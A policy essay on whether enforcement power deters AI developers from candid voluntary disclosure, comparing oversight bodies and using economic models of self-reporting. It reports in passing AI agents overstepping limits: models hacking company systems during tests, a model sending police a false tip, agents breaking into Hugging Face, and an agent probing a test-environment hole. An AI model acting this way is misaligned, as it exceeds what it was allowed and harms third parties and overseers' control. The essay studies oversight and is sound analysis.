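# Whether enforcement power discourages candid voluntary disclosure by AI developers

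## What AI developers can tell a government, and what it can do with it

Governments learn most of what they know about the newest artificial intelligence from the companies that build it. These companies hold the models before release, run most of the tests and keep the logs of what went wrong. Since 2023, several governments have set up offices to examine some of this themselves. Britain and the United States have institutes that study AI models but have no legal power over the developers. The European Union's office can demand information and, through the European Commission, impose fines. The dispute over which approach is better is largely about whether the prospect of a penalty discourages voluntary disclosure, which is information or access that a developer gives without a legal duty to do so.

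On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that some of them had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, according to Reuters' *Britain says it is open to AI regulation if voluntary safeguards fall short*. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, says the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation.

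A company that finds something like this in its own records has to decide whom to tell. It can tell the victims, who may sue, or a research institute, which may learn from the event and may also mention it to a ministry. If a regulator has jurisdiction, the company can report to it and risk a fine. It can also publish everything, or fix the test and say nothing. The law settles some of this (a duty to report a cyberattack may apply) but leaves much to the company's discretion, especially the account of why the model did what it did.

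### What there is to disclose

Access to the model itself matters most, because so much else depends on it. Before a model goes on sale, outsiders cannot test it unless the developer gives them access. After that, anyone with an account can test it, but the public version has safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests, so it is hard to measure what the model could do without them. Developers frequently give government testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and some of the models tested remain unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards agency. Without the developer's help, outsiders can get such a version only if the model is open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes its files, and they have the skill to strip the safeguards out.

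Test results are only slightly easier to get. When Britain founded its institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology observed in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, and that no one outside, including governments, could verify them. Institutes have since run many tests of their own. An outsider can also repeat a published test on a released model to check whether the reported results look right, but cannot reconstruct a test that the company ran and never mentioned.

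Outsiders are best at finding weaknesses in a model's safeguards. People don't need inside knowledge to discover a jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that the model drops its refusals, and many try once a model is public. They are much worse at finding weaknesses in the developer's own security, such as those that would let a thief copy the model. These may stay hidden until the theft happens.

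For incidents, the answer depends on where the damage fell and partly on what "incident" means. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from a US government workshop, separates attacks on an AI system (someone steals the model or poisons its training data) from harm caused by the system's use or malfunction. The Anthropic case is of the second kind. In October 2026 three US agencies gave a narrower definition, described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Under it, a control incident occurs when an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. The agencies count an action as instructed if an attacker tricked the agent into it, so the definition excludes those cases.

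Victims of such an incident may notice an intruder but have little way of telling that it was an AI model, or whose. TechRadar's contributor counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates that the true number is probably more than 80 and that about half reached an outside party. The contributor works for a security vendor and compiled the larger tally personally, so these figures are tentative. The delays reported in the same piece are more informative. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and Anthropic could not have disclosed it before noticing it. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened.

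That leaves near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The October definition covers anything short of an incident that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Suppose an agent finds a hole in its test environment and an engineer closes it before the agent gets through. There is no victim and no public trace, and perhaps four people know. An outsider has almost no chance of finding out unless an employee talks. Near misses are therefore the part of the record that depends most on a developer's willingness to disclose. A legal duty to report is also hardest to enforce for near misses, because an authority can't punish a failure to report unless it detects it.

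### Four powers that the debate runs together

Giving an AI institute "teeth" can refer to at least four powers, and people who want this often have different powers in mind from people who fear the result.

The power to compel information is a legal power to demand documents, answers or access to a model. It does not determine what happens if the documents suggest a problem.

Most people picture enforcement as the power to punish a developer for what its information reveals. A government could fine the developer, order it to change something or ban a release because of the fault it has just described. This is the power that could make a company regret being candid.

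The power to punish silence or falsehood, by contrast, encourages candour. Without it, a demand for information is little more than a request. It can also apply when disclosure is voluntary. Under US federal law, it is a crime to knowingly make a false statement to a federal agency on a material point, even if the speaker had no duty to say anything, so a developer in a voluntary programme may decline to answer but may not lie.

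The last power, which gets too little attention, is the power to publish information or pass it on. A body that cannot act against a developer may share information with one that can. Under its founding document, the British institute was to share findings, where appropriate, with regulators, other companies, foreign partners and the public. In the United States, NIST notes that evaluators from across government may take part in its centre's tests. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, apparently within days of a test by the centre, which is part of the same department. Transformer's reporting suggests that the test had little influence on the decision, but a developer's lawyer would still notice that the restrictions came soon after it.

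Developers may also worry that what they disclose will be used in court. The October practices ask them to share incidents and near misses voluntarily with two government centres, neither of which can fine anyone, after making any reports the law requires. A National Law Review article written for companies predicts that the new definitions will appear in litigation, and advises firms to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege. The usual legal answer to this worry is a use restriction, a rule that information given for one purpose may not be used for another. Such a rule is separate from whether the recipient can impose penalties.

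"Institute" and "regulator", then, are names for bundles of these powers, and a legislature can tie the bundles differently. A research-only institute can neither demand access nor impose penalties, though it can usually publish or pass things on. A regulator typically holds all four powers. Four bodies show the range:

- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a research organisation inside the British government that tests leading models before and after release.
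- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the office within NIST that tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence".
- The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.
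- The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and has nothing to do with AI, but its bundle is one that no AI body in this list has.

| Body | Compel information | Punish what it reveals | Punish silence or falsehood | Publish or pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | No | No | No power of its own | Yes |
| CAISI | No | No | No power of its own; prosecutors can charge a knowing lie | Passes findings to other agencies; publication curtailed in 2026 |
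| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes, through the Commission | Yes, through the Commission | Yes, within confidentiality rules |
| NTSB | Yes | No | Through the courts | Yes |

The table leaves out some details. The NTSB finds the probable cause of an accident and issues recommendations, but its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* also lists among its duties hearing appeals against penalties imposed by the aviation regulator, so it rules on penalties that it cannot initiate. CAISI's last cell has changed within the year. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, and Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) found in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. A developer might welcome that, but it also means that the public can no longer see much of what developers' cooperation produces.

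### Amount and candour

Candour here means telling an outside body what it would want to know, including unfavourable facts it did not know to ask for. This is different from disclosing a lot. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and in August Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that AISI had pre-deployment access (access for testing before release) to almost every frontier model from a Western company. These are real achievements, but they show access rather than candour. A developer could deliver every model on time without ever mentioning that something went wrong in a training run three weeks earlier, while another might refuse all outside testing yet report its failures promptly and in full.

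The amount of disclosure is fairly simple to establish by counting models, days of testing before release, versions without safeguards and reports filed. Candour is harder to establish. The best evidence would be a developer volunteering, soon after discovering it, an unfavourable fact that the government had not asked about and could not have found. A disclosure made the day before a newspaper story is weaker evidence than one made with no story in prospect. It also helps to compare disclosures with what surfaces later through victims, former employees or court papers, since a gap between the two records shows what the developer held back. A healthy share of near misses among the reports is also a good sign, because they are the easiest thing to leave out.

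This evidence is not conclusive. If reports fell after a government introduced fines, developers might have become more guarded or safer, or their lawyers might have moved the same facts from a voluntary channel to a compulsory one. A rise could reflect more incidents or more trivial reports. The best test would compare what the same company told two bodies with different powers about the same kind of event, but judging those accounts would still require some independent knowledge of the event.

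The October practices suggest where voluntary and compelled reports would differ. They call for voluntary reports to focus on the agent's unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, not only on the system it compromised. A statute can require a company to report that a breach happened, when it happened and who the target was, but it is much harder to require the company's best guess at the cause, including the embarrassing parts.

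### The two positions

People who want to keep the institute separate from the enforcer argue that developers speak more freely to a body that cannot penalize them. Outsiders cannot find the most useful facts, so a government learns them only if the people who know them choose to talk. A possible fine gives those people, and the lawyers who review what they write, a reason to say as little as possible. The British institute's founding document argued that information sharing needs "a trusted actor" and offered the institute as an intermediary. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, makes a related point in the slides of NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to an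 authority, and it warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. On this view, the two activities need different recipients, and a government that merges them will still receive formal notices but lose the continuous exchange of information.

Their opponents answer that developers can withdraw voluntary access whenever they choose. Associated Press notes that the largest developers can limit what independent evaluators see, or dispense with them, and a public institute without legal powers could not compel a company that treated it the same way. The developer's goodwill is not always enough either. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending an American review. An institute that needs the companies' consent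 for its daily work also has a motive not to annoy them, which could lead to capture, where its judgement bends towards their interests. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up part of this case in November 2026. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British oversight, along with the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to stop. On this account, developers are candid with a powerless body only about what they are content for it to know, and they disclose the facts they most want to hide only when hiding them would do them more harm than disclosure.

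## How a possible penalty changes the decision to disclose

Both positions make a prediction about the same decision. A developer knows of a fault that the government has not noticed, and has to choose between reporting it and keeping quiet. If it looks only at costs and benefits, it reports when

s + k − b < p × S

The left side is the developer's net loss from disclosing. Here s is the penalty the developer still faces after reporting the fault, k covers other losses from disclosing, such as leaks to competitors, lawsuits or a delayed release, and b covers the benefits, such as technical help with the repair or goodwill in a ministry. The right side is the expected penalty for staying silent, where p is the chance that the authority finds out anyway and S is the penalty it then imposes.

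Suppose S is $10 million, k is $0.5 million and b is zero. The five arrangements below then have these outcomes, with penalties in millions of dollars.

| Arrangement | s | S | Reports if p is above | At p = 0.3 | At p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full penalty even for those who report | 10 | 10 | Never reports | Silent | Silent |
| Reporting cuts the penalty to 4 | 4 | 10 | 0.45 | Silent | Reports |
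| Reporting cuts the penalty to 2 | 2 | 10 | 0.25 | Reports | Reports |
| No penalties anywhere | 0 | 0 | Never reports | Silent | Silent |
| Immune channel beside a regulator that punishes concealment | 0 | 10 | 0.05 | Reports | Reports |

A regulator that fines a confessed fault as heavily as a discovered one gets no reports, even if it is certain to discover every fault, because the developer loses 10.5 by reporting and at most 10 by staying silent. People who want a separate institute are right to fear that arrangement. But abolishing penalties does not ensure disclosure, because a developer with nothing to lose by staying silent reports only if b exceeds 0.5. An immune channel, which imposes no penalty on those who use it, works much better when a regulator elsewhere can punish concealment. Aviation has a channel of roughly this kind.

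Whether a new enforcement power makes a developer more or less forthcoming depends on how much of the penalty it still faces after reporting. With no penalties, a developer that gains b = 0.7 from reporting, at a cost of 0.5, will report. Suppose a legislature then introduces a fine of 10, and a developer that stays silent has a probability p = 0.3 of being fined. If a developer that reports still pays 40% of the fine, reporting has a net cost of 3.8 and silence has an expected cost of 3, so the developer stops reporting. If it pays only 20%, the net cost of reporting is 1.8 and it continues to report. More generally, a larger fine encourages disclosure when the fraction still paid after reporting is smaller than p, and discourages it when that fraction is larger.

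The rule is crude because it treats a company as a single decision-maker that cares only about money, and it leaves out the costs of discovery other than the official penalty. Suppose a fault that someone else reveals costs the developer 3 million more in lawsuits and lost customers than the same fault reported early. At p = 0.3, this adds 0.9 million to the expected cost of silence, which is enough to outweigh k even without a regulator. Some of developers' openness towards an institute without enforcement power may therefore be due to the risk of lawsuits and bad publicity.

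### Enforcement as the reason to report

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) modelled the core of this decision in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. They started from the observation that firms and individuals often report their own offences, presumably because they fear harsher treatment if they don't. In their basic model, an authority examines people at random with probability p and fines the offenders it finds. It also offers a lower fine to anyone who self-reports, and does not examine those who do. The model has no k or b, so an offender accepts the offer if the lower fine is no more than p × S.

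Suppose the authority sets the lower fine exactly at that level, which is 3 when p is 0.3 and S is 10. A potential offender's expected fine is still 3, so the same people commit the offence. But if 200 out of 1,000 firms offend, the authority examines 240 firms instead of 300, because the 200 have already confessed. Offenders who dislike risk also gain, because they pay a certain fine instead of risking a larger one. If k is included and equals 0.5, the fine for those who report has to fall below 2.5.

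The discount also has to grow as detection becomes less likely. A fine of 10 must fall by 5 when the probability of detection, p, is 0.5, and by 9 when p is 0.1. Kaplow and Shavell apply the same reasoning to timing. Someone who confesses before the police have any evidence should get a large reduction, but only a small one if the case is nearly complete. In their model, the best scheme with self-reporting always includes some chance of examination, while an authority without self-reporting might rationally stop examining people if examinations cost enough.

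In this theory, people report only because the authority has enforcement power. The basic model covers only the admission that an offence took place. The extension to several offences of different gravity comes closer to candour, because a guilty party can confess to a less serious offence than the one it committed. The authority prevents this by examining some of the people who confess to minor offences. Suppose the penalty is 4 for confessing a serious offence, 1 for confessing a minor one, and 10 in total for being caught passing off a serious offence as minor. Understating the offence then lowers the penalty by 3 if it goes undetected and raises it by 6 if it is caught, so the authority has to check at least a third of the minor confessions. An office that cannot verify reports cannot prevent understatement this way, however leniently it treats those who come forward.

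Many offenders stay silent in practice, and Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons. The discount may be too small. Some people misjudge the odds of being caught or the size of the penalty, or do not realise that what they did was an offence. Others know from their own circumstances that discovery is unlikely. The last reason matters a good deal for AI, because p in the rule is the developer's own estimate for a particular event, and an industry average is a poor guide to it. A team that closed a hole in a test environment before an agent escaped may put p at 0.02 even if the regulator finds half of all serious breaches.

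The model assigns no value to what other firms could learn from a report, which limits its use for near misses. Reports are valuable in the model mainly because they save the authority the cost of policing, though a footnote adds that early word of something like a toxic spill can reduce the damage. Kaplow and Shavell also note that when reports cost money to process, it may not be worth asking people to report acts whose harm falls below some threshold. That makes sense for an improper left turn, but it would be a poor guide to an event that harmed nobody and revealed how the next one could cause harm.

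### Firms that would rather not know

A developer often knows about a fault only because it went looking, so a possible penalty can discourage it from searching for faults as well as from reporting them.

American environmental regulators faced this problem in the 1990s. Some companies audited their own emissions, corrected problems that officials might never have detected, and then received substantial fines for what the audits had found. The brewer Coors, in Colorado, was a much-discussed case. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) recounts that companies called for protection and that several states responded with a self-evaluative privilege, which keeps confidential documents from a regular audit programme out of court. Others proposed immunity for firms that reported and corrected their violations.

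A penalty discount can be large enough to make firms report the faults they know about but too small to make them look for faults. The decision rule can show this if the chance of discovery depends on whether the firm has looked. Suppose the chance is 0.1 for a firm that never looks and 0.3 for one that does, because looking leaves test results and emails behind. If the reduced penalty is 2 and k is 0.5, a firm that has looked and found a fault will report it, because reporting costs 2.5 and staying silent has an expected cost of 3. A firm with the same fault that never looked expects to pay only 1. Not looking therefore saves it 1.5 plus the cost of the audit, so it has no reason to look unless repairing the fault is worth at least that much to it for other reasons.

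Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, treat testing for compliance and achieving it as separate incentive problems. They argue that the conventional remedies fail and that fines should depend on how much effort a firm put into investigating itself. In the example, the authority could raise the fine from 10 to 30 for a firm that never looked and is later found to have a fault. The expected fine for not looking is then 3, so looking is cheaper. The higher fine deters firms only if the authority still inspects those that report nothing and can judge how much effort a firm made.

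AI developers look for problems mostly by reading what their agents did. A company with less monitoring than Anthropic might never have noticed the false tip to the Philadelphia police. This effort is easier to judge than honesty, because an outsider with access can check whether a developer keeps the logs of its test runs, how much of them anyone reviews, and how soon.

### Reports that say little

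A developer may also report on time but convey almost nothing. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a better-informed sender whose message influences the actions of a receiver with somewhat different goals. They found that in equilibrium the sender never reveals the exact truth, only which of several ranges it falls in.

Their standard example uses a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the scale measures how serious an incident was, and the government wants to respond in exact proportion. The developer wants a response weaker by a fixed amount d, but not so weak that the fault recurs. If the government believed exact figures, the developer would understate every figure, and the government would learn to add the difference back, so exact figures would become useless. Broad bands can still convey information. When d is 0.1, there can be at most two bands, and the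 developer calls everything up to 0.7 minor and everything above it serious. It would not call an incident at 0.8 minor, because the government's response would then be 0.35, much weaker than the 0.7 the developer wants. When d is 0.05, a third band becomes possible. Once d reaches 0.25, no message conveys any information.

Crawford and Sobel showed that communication can be more informative the closer the two sides' preferences are. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found and repaired mistakes in the proof that equilibria exist in which the sender reveals only the range where the truth lies. A fine gives the developer another reason to want a mild response, which widens the gap between its preferences and the regulator's. A possible penalty can therefore make incident reports less informative without reducing their number. A legal duty can secure a report of every incident and still yield only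 "a minor event, since resolved". This loss of candour is the best theoretical argument for keeping the enforcer at a distance.

But it applies to statements that nobody can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with work in which the receiver can verify what it hears and the sender may withhold information but not lie. Silence then hurts the sender, because a receiver who knows that a document exists but does not get it can assume the worst. US law on false statements to federal agencies brings disclosure closer to this second situation, as does a power to demand logs. Neither helps when the government does not know there was anything to withhold.

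### What environmental disclosures measured

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its Audit Policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000. The policy is a safe harbour, a rule that reduces or removes penalties for those who report a fault under stated conditions. Firms that find, disclose and correct their own violations receive lighter sanctions, but they must give up what they saved by breaking the rule, so that they don't profit from the violation. Formally, the policy only guides officials' discretion to prosecute. In 2005 the agency inspected or evaluated only about 21,000 of the roughly 1.1 million facilities under its rules, or about 2%, and some 1,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy.

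For *Turning Themselves In*, Short and Toffel assembled a comprehensive dataset of the policy's use and examined how enforcement, state law, community pressure and the character of the organisation were related to whether facilities disclosed. Facilities were more likely to disclose if the authorities had recently inspected them or taken action against them, or if an EPA initiative had singled them out for closer scrutiny. Larger facilities also disclosed more. Short and Toffel found some evidence that state immunity laws encouraged disclosure, but none that audit privilege did.

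Most of these results fit the rule. A recent inspection raises a manager's estimate of p, and immunity lowers s. The privilege result is less odd than it looks, because a privilege protects the documents a search produces but doesn't reward reporting what the search found. Still, inspectors tend to go where they expect trouble, so the facilities they visited may have had more to disclose.

*Corporate self-policing and the environment*, by contrast, finds no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy, and concludes that agencies can do relatively little to encourage self-policing. It compares all 551 companies that disclosed at least one violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that did not use the policy and whose violations the authorities discovered in the same period. Neither result settles whether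 enforcement encourages disclosure, and the choice of comparison group probably accounts for part of the disagreement. Companies whose violations the authorities discovered are likely to have been inspected more than average, so a study that uses them as the baseline is unlikely to show that inspection prompts disclosure, even if it does.

There is much less dispute about what the companies disclosed. In the 551-company comparison, firms tended to use the policy to disclose reporting violations, such as a missing or late form, rather than more serious breaches of emission limits or permits. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* also found that the policy encouraged disclosure and that the disclosed violations were minor compared with those that conventional EPA enforcement uncovered. A count of disclosures would have made the programme look successful, but a regulator would have learned rather little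 from the disclosures about the worst pollution.

Protecting those who report can also increase harm. Guerrero and Innes studied industries at state level from 1989 to 2003, as states adopted different protections. Privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution and government enforcement, which they attribute to more self-auditing. Sweeping immunity raised pollution because it weakened the incentive to prevent it. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, this happens because a firm that can always confess without penalty no longer expects to pay p × S for causing harm. In the table's last row, the cost of a fault to the developer drops from 3 to 0.5. Immunity for a near miss, where there is no damage to deter, weakens deterrence much less than immunity for an actual breach.

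### What antitrust confessions measured

Competition authorities offer the most generous deal for confessing. Under US leniency policy, which the Justice Department revised in 1993, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to report it and cooperate fully can avoid government penalties altogether. Later confessors do not get this protection, which changes p as well as s. If the authority has a 0.1 chance of uncovering a four-member cartel on its own, and each of a member's three partners has a 0.2 chance of confessing, a member that stays silent faces a chance of about 0.54 that the cartel will be exposed. Each member also knows that the others are making the same calculation.

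In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) tested whether the leniency policy worked. Undiscovered cartels can't be counted, so he modeled how the number of discoveries should change if leniency makes detection more likely and discourages new cartels. Discoveries should rise sharply as existing cartels are exposed, then fall as fewer new ones form. He compared this pattern with the complete set of US cartel indictments and information reports (another kind of charging document) over 20 years. The results were consistent with improvements in both detection and deterrence, though the evidence is indirect.

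Borrell, García and colleagues (2019) report in *25 Years of Leniency Programs* that 60 of 89 European Commission cartel cases began with a leniency application. They also used 196 EU and Spanish decisions to study how long cartels lasted, relying on the gap between the EU's introduction of leniency in 1996 and Spain's in 2008. If leniency works, the weakest cartels should collapse at once, leaving the more stable ones for the authorities to discover. Cartels that formed before leniency was introduced and ended afterwards did last longer than those in the control group, while cartels that formed under leniency were shorter-lived. Borrell and colleagues interpret the later fall in discoveries as a sign of deterrence rather than better hiding, but they acknowledge that they can observe only discovered cartels.

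That caveat is a large one, because most of the published estimates collected in *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* put the detection rate between 10% and 33%. With S at 10 and k at 0.5, the penalty after confession would have to fall below 0.5 at a 10% detection rate and below 2.8 at 33%. Near-total leniency looks reasonable on this arithmetic. Spagnolo and Marvão, in *Cartels and Leniency*, agree that leniency is a powerful way to get firms to report, but warn that an authority can abuse it to collect many convictions at the expense of deterrence.

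Neither the environmental nor the antitrust studies measured how candid firms were. Short and Toffel measured which facilities used a programme, and Miller measured the flow of cases over time. A cartel confession carries more substance than a late form, because the authority makes immunity conditional on full cooperation and can check one member's account against the others'. A safe harbour for AI developers should therefore reward the content of a report and not merely its submission, as several proposals try to do.

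### How the terms differ for AI developers

For events inside the company, especially near misses, p is very low. A developer usually has no co-conspirator who might report it first. The closest equivalents are employees, outside evaluation partners and the cloud companies that rent it computers. Legal protection for whistleblowers raises p by making employees more likely to report, and would do so even if the body receiving the developer's own reports had no power to punish.

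The other costs of disclosure are large. A frank account of why a model misbehaved can help a plaintiff's lawyer, reveal training methods to competitors and delay a release worth far more than most fines. It can also reach officials other than the intended recipient. Since the export controls on Mythos and Fable, developers have had reason to include that risk in k. A promise from the receiving office not to fine anyone does not reduce any of these costs.

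Together, these two differences can cause arrangements that work elsewhere to fail. Suppose a near miss has a 0.02 chance of being detected (p), disclosing it would cost the developer 3 million (k), and the fine for silence is 10 million (S). The expected penalty for silence is then only 0.2 million, so even full immunity won't induce disclosure unless the developer gains more than 2.8 million from it. For the fine alone to be enough, S would have to exceed 150 million. It seems far more practical to reduce k, for instance with a use restriction that keeps reports out of litigation, or to raise p by inspecting logs. For incidents with outside victims, p may be 0.3 or more, and the usual combination of a credible fine and a generous discount for disclosure has a good chance of working.

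Finally, there are very few developers at the frontier, and they deal with the same officials repeatedly. If an office treats one honest report harshly, every other company's lawyers will raise it with the office, while an office that keeps its word can build trust that a single encounter would never produce. A developer caught concealing something also makes its later reports less credible, which gives it another reason to disclose. However, removing the company's name from a report offers little protection when only a handful of companies could have written it. There are also too few developers for studies like those of the Audit Policy, which could compare hundreds of disclosing companies.

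## What institutes without powers of punishment are shown

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the British arrangement before the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee on 8 July 2026. Charlie Maynard, a committee member, had complained that AISI had no statutory authority to obtain models before release. Narayan answered that the legal basis mattered less than the result, according to the transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He said that to his knowledge no country, "certainly outside the United States", had pre-deployment access because a statute required it. He added that Britain was the only country apart from the United States with such access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that AISI had evaluated all the main recent ones.

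According to Narayan, none of these companies is incorporated in Britain or trains its models there, and they cooperate because the government built a capable institute. He credited the institute's access to "state capacity" rather than regulation. He did not rule out a statute, but he wanted anyone proposing one to show that it would not damage an arrangement that already works.

Narayan's argument about the burden of proof is hard to fault, but he never mentioned penalties. If developers come to AISI because it is good at testing, they might well keep coming even if it could fine them. His comparison with other countries is also weaker than it sounds, because hardly anyone had tried enforcement. Under the AI Act as the EU adopted it, the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026, less than four weeks after the hearing. Narayan called Britain's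 access "very tenuous", which is as much a reason to want a firmer arrangement as to be careful about changing the current one.

### Inside an AISI test

An AISI test starts when a developer gives the institute access to an unreleased model. What the developer hands over varies. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed developers about their outside testing. OpenAI answered that assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) and the final launch candidates. It named the British and American institutes among the groups it had worked with.

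For work on safeguards, developers also share information about the defences. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute credits Anthropic and OpenAI with providing non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Testers who know how the layers fit together can attack each one separately. A member of the public whose request fails can't tell whether the model refused it or a separate filter blocked it.

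The testers then look for failures. OpenAI describes independent testing of its models as open-ended, with outside teams using their own methods to assess a particular capability. Narayan told the committee that AISI focuses mainly on hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over a model. No law specifies how long a test lasts, and the developer sets the release date.

When AISI finds a way round the safeguards, it works with the developer to close it, ideally before attackers find it. To help protect critical infrastructure, the institute also shares what it learns with the national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, none of which regulates AI developers.

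The public learns the least about an institute's findings. Much of what it does learn comes from the system card, a document the developer issues with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards, so the developer is summarizing findings about its own product. Maynard complained that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and had only interim results, from a compressed test, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail, which suggests that the full results go well beyond what the developers publish.

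The terms of such work are easier to see in the case of METR, a nonprofit that tests models and, like AISI, cannot penalise anyone. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final model, a version without safeguards and updated answers to a questionnaire about risks. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This was far more than OpenAI shows the public. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication, so OpenAI kept control over how much the public would learn. A government institute may get better terms.

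### The American agreements and Executive Order 14409

OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models to CAISI since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do so in May 2026, and the first two companies renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The Next Web reports that any of the five can withdraw at any time. The testers check whether the models could help with biological weapons, automate hacking or act autonomously in ways that would be hard to control at scale.

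President Trump added another route on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides with the help of classified benchmark tests. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. That release may come well before the public launch.

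On paper, the order protects confidentiality broadly, making access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and non-disclosure. "Use" could cover the kind of use restriction that developers' lawyers want, but the order does not define the term. The order also creates no right that a company could enforce against the government in court, so a developer that wants a binding promise has to find it in the framework or a separate agreement.

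The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed this as unknown, along with which models the framework covers. If the framework does prevent such sharing, AISI could lose access to much of what it now sees.

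The order's section on frontier models expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's note to clients, notes that developers keep control over release dates and that the framework relies on incentives to take part rather than on statutory enforcement. But this does not restrict the rest of the government. The same order directed the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, and in the same month the administration restricted two of Anthropic's models. What a developer tells CAISI may also reach more of the government than before. Two former officials told Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

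Under the order, a developer hands over a model but does not have to report what went wrong while building it. The October practices come closer to asking for candour, because they ask for reports of control incidents and near misses. They also call on developers to share details publicly, where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

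### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late for some of the worst problems. Its example is from that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the finished model could not have caught it.

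As a remedy, Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to this in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments that includes audits and third-party evaluation (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

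Anthropic made the first announcement, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). It and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and Anthropic admitted that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic next gave METR's staff employee-level access, on terms set out in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, described their own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* respectively.

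| Evaluator and host | Scale | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, without Anthropic's approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of one chapter of a risk report | Limited information for that chapter, on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
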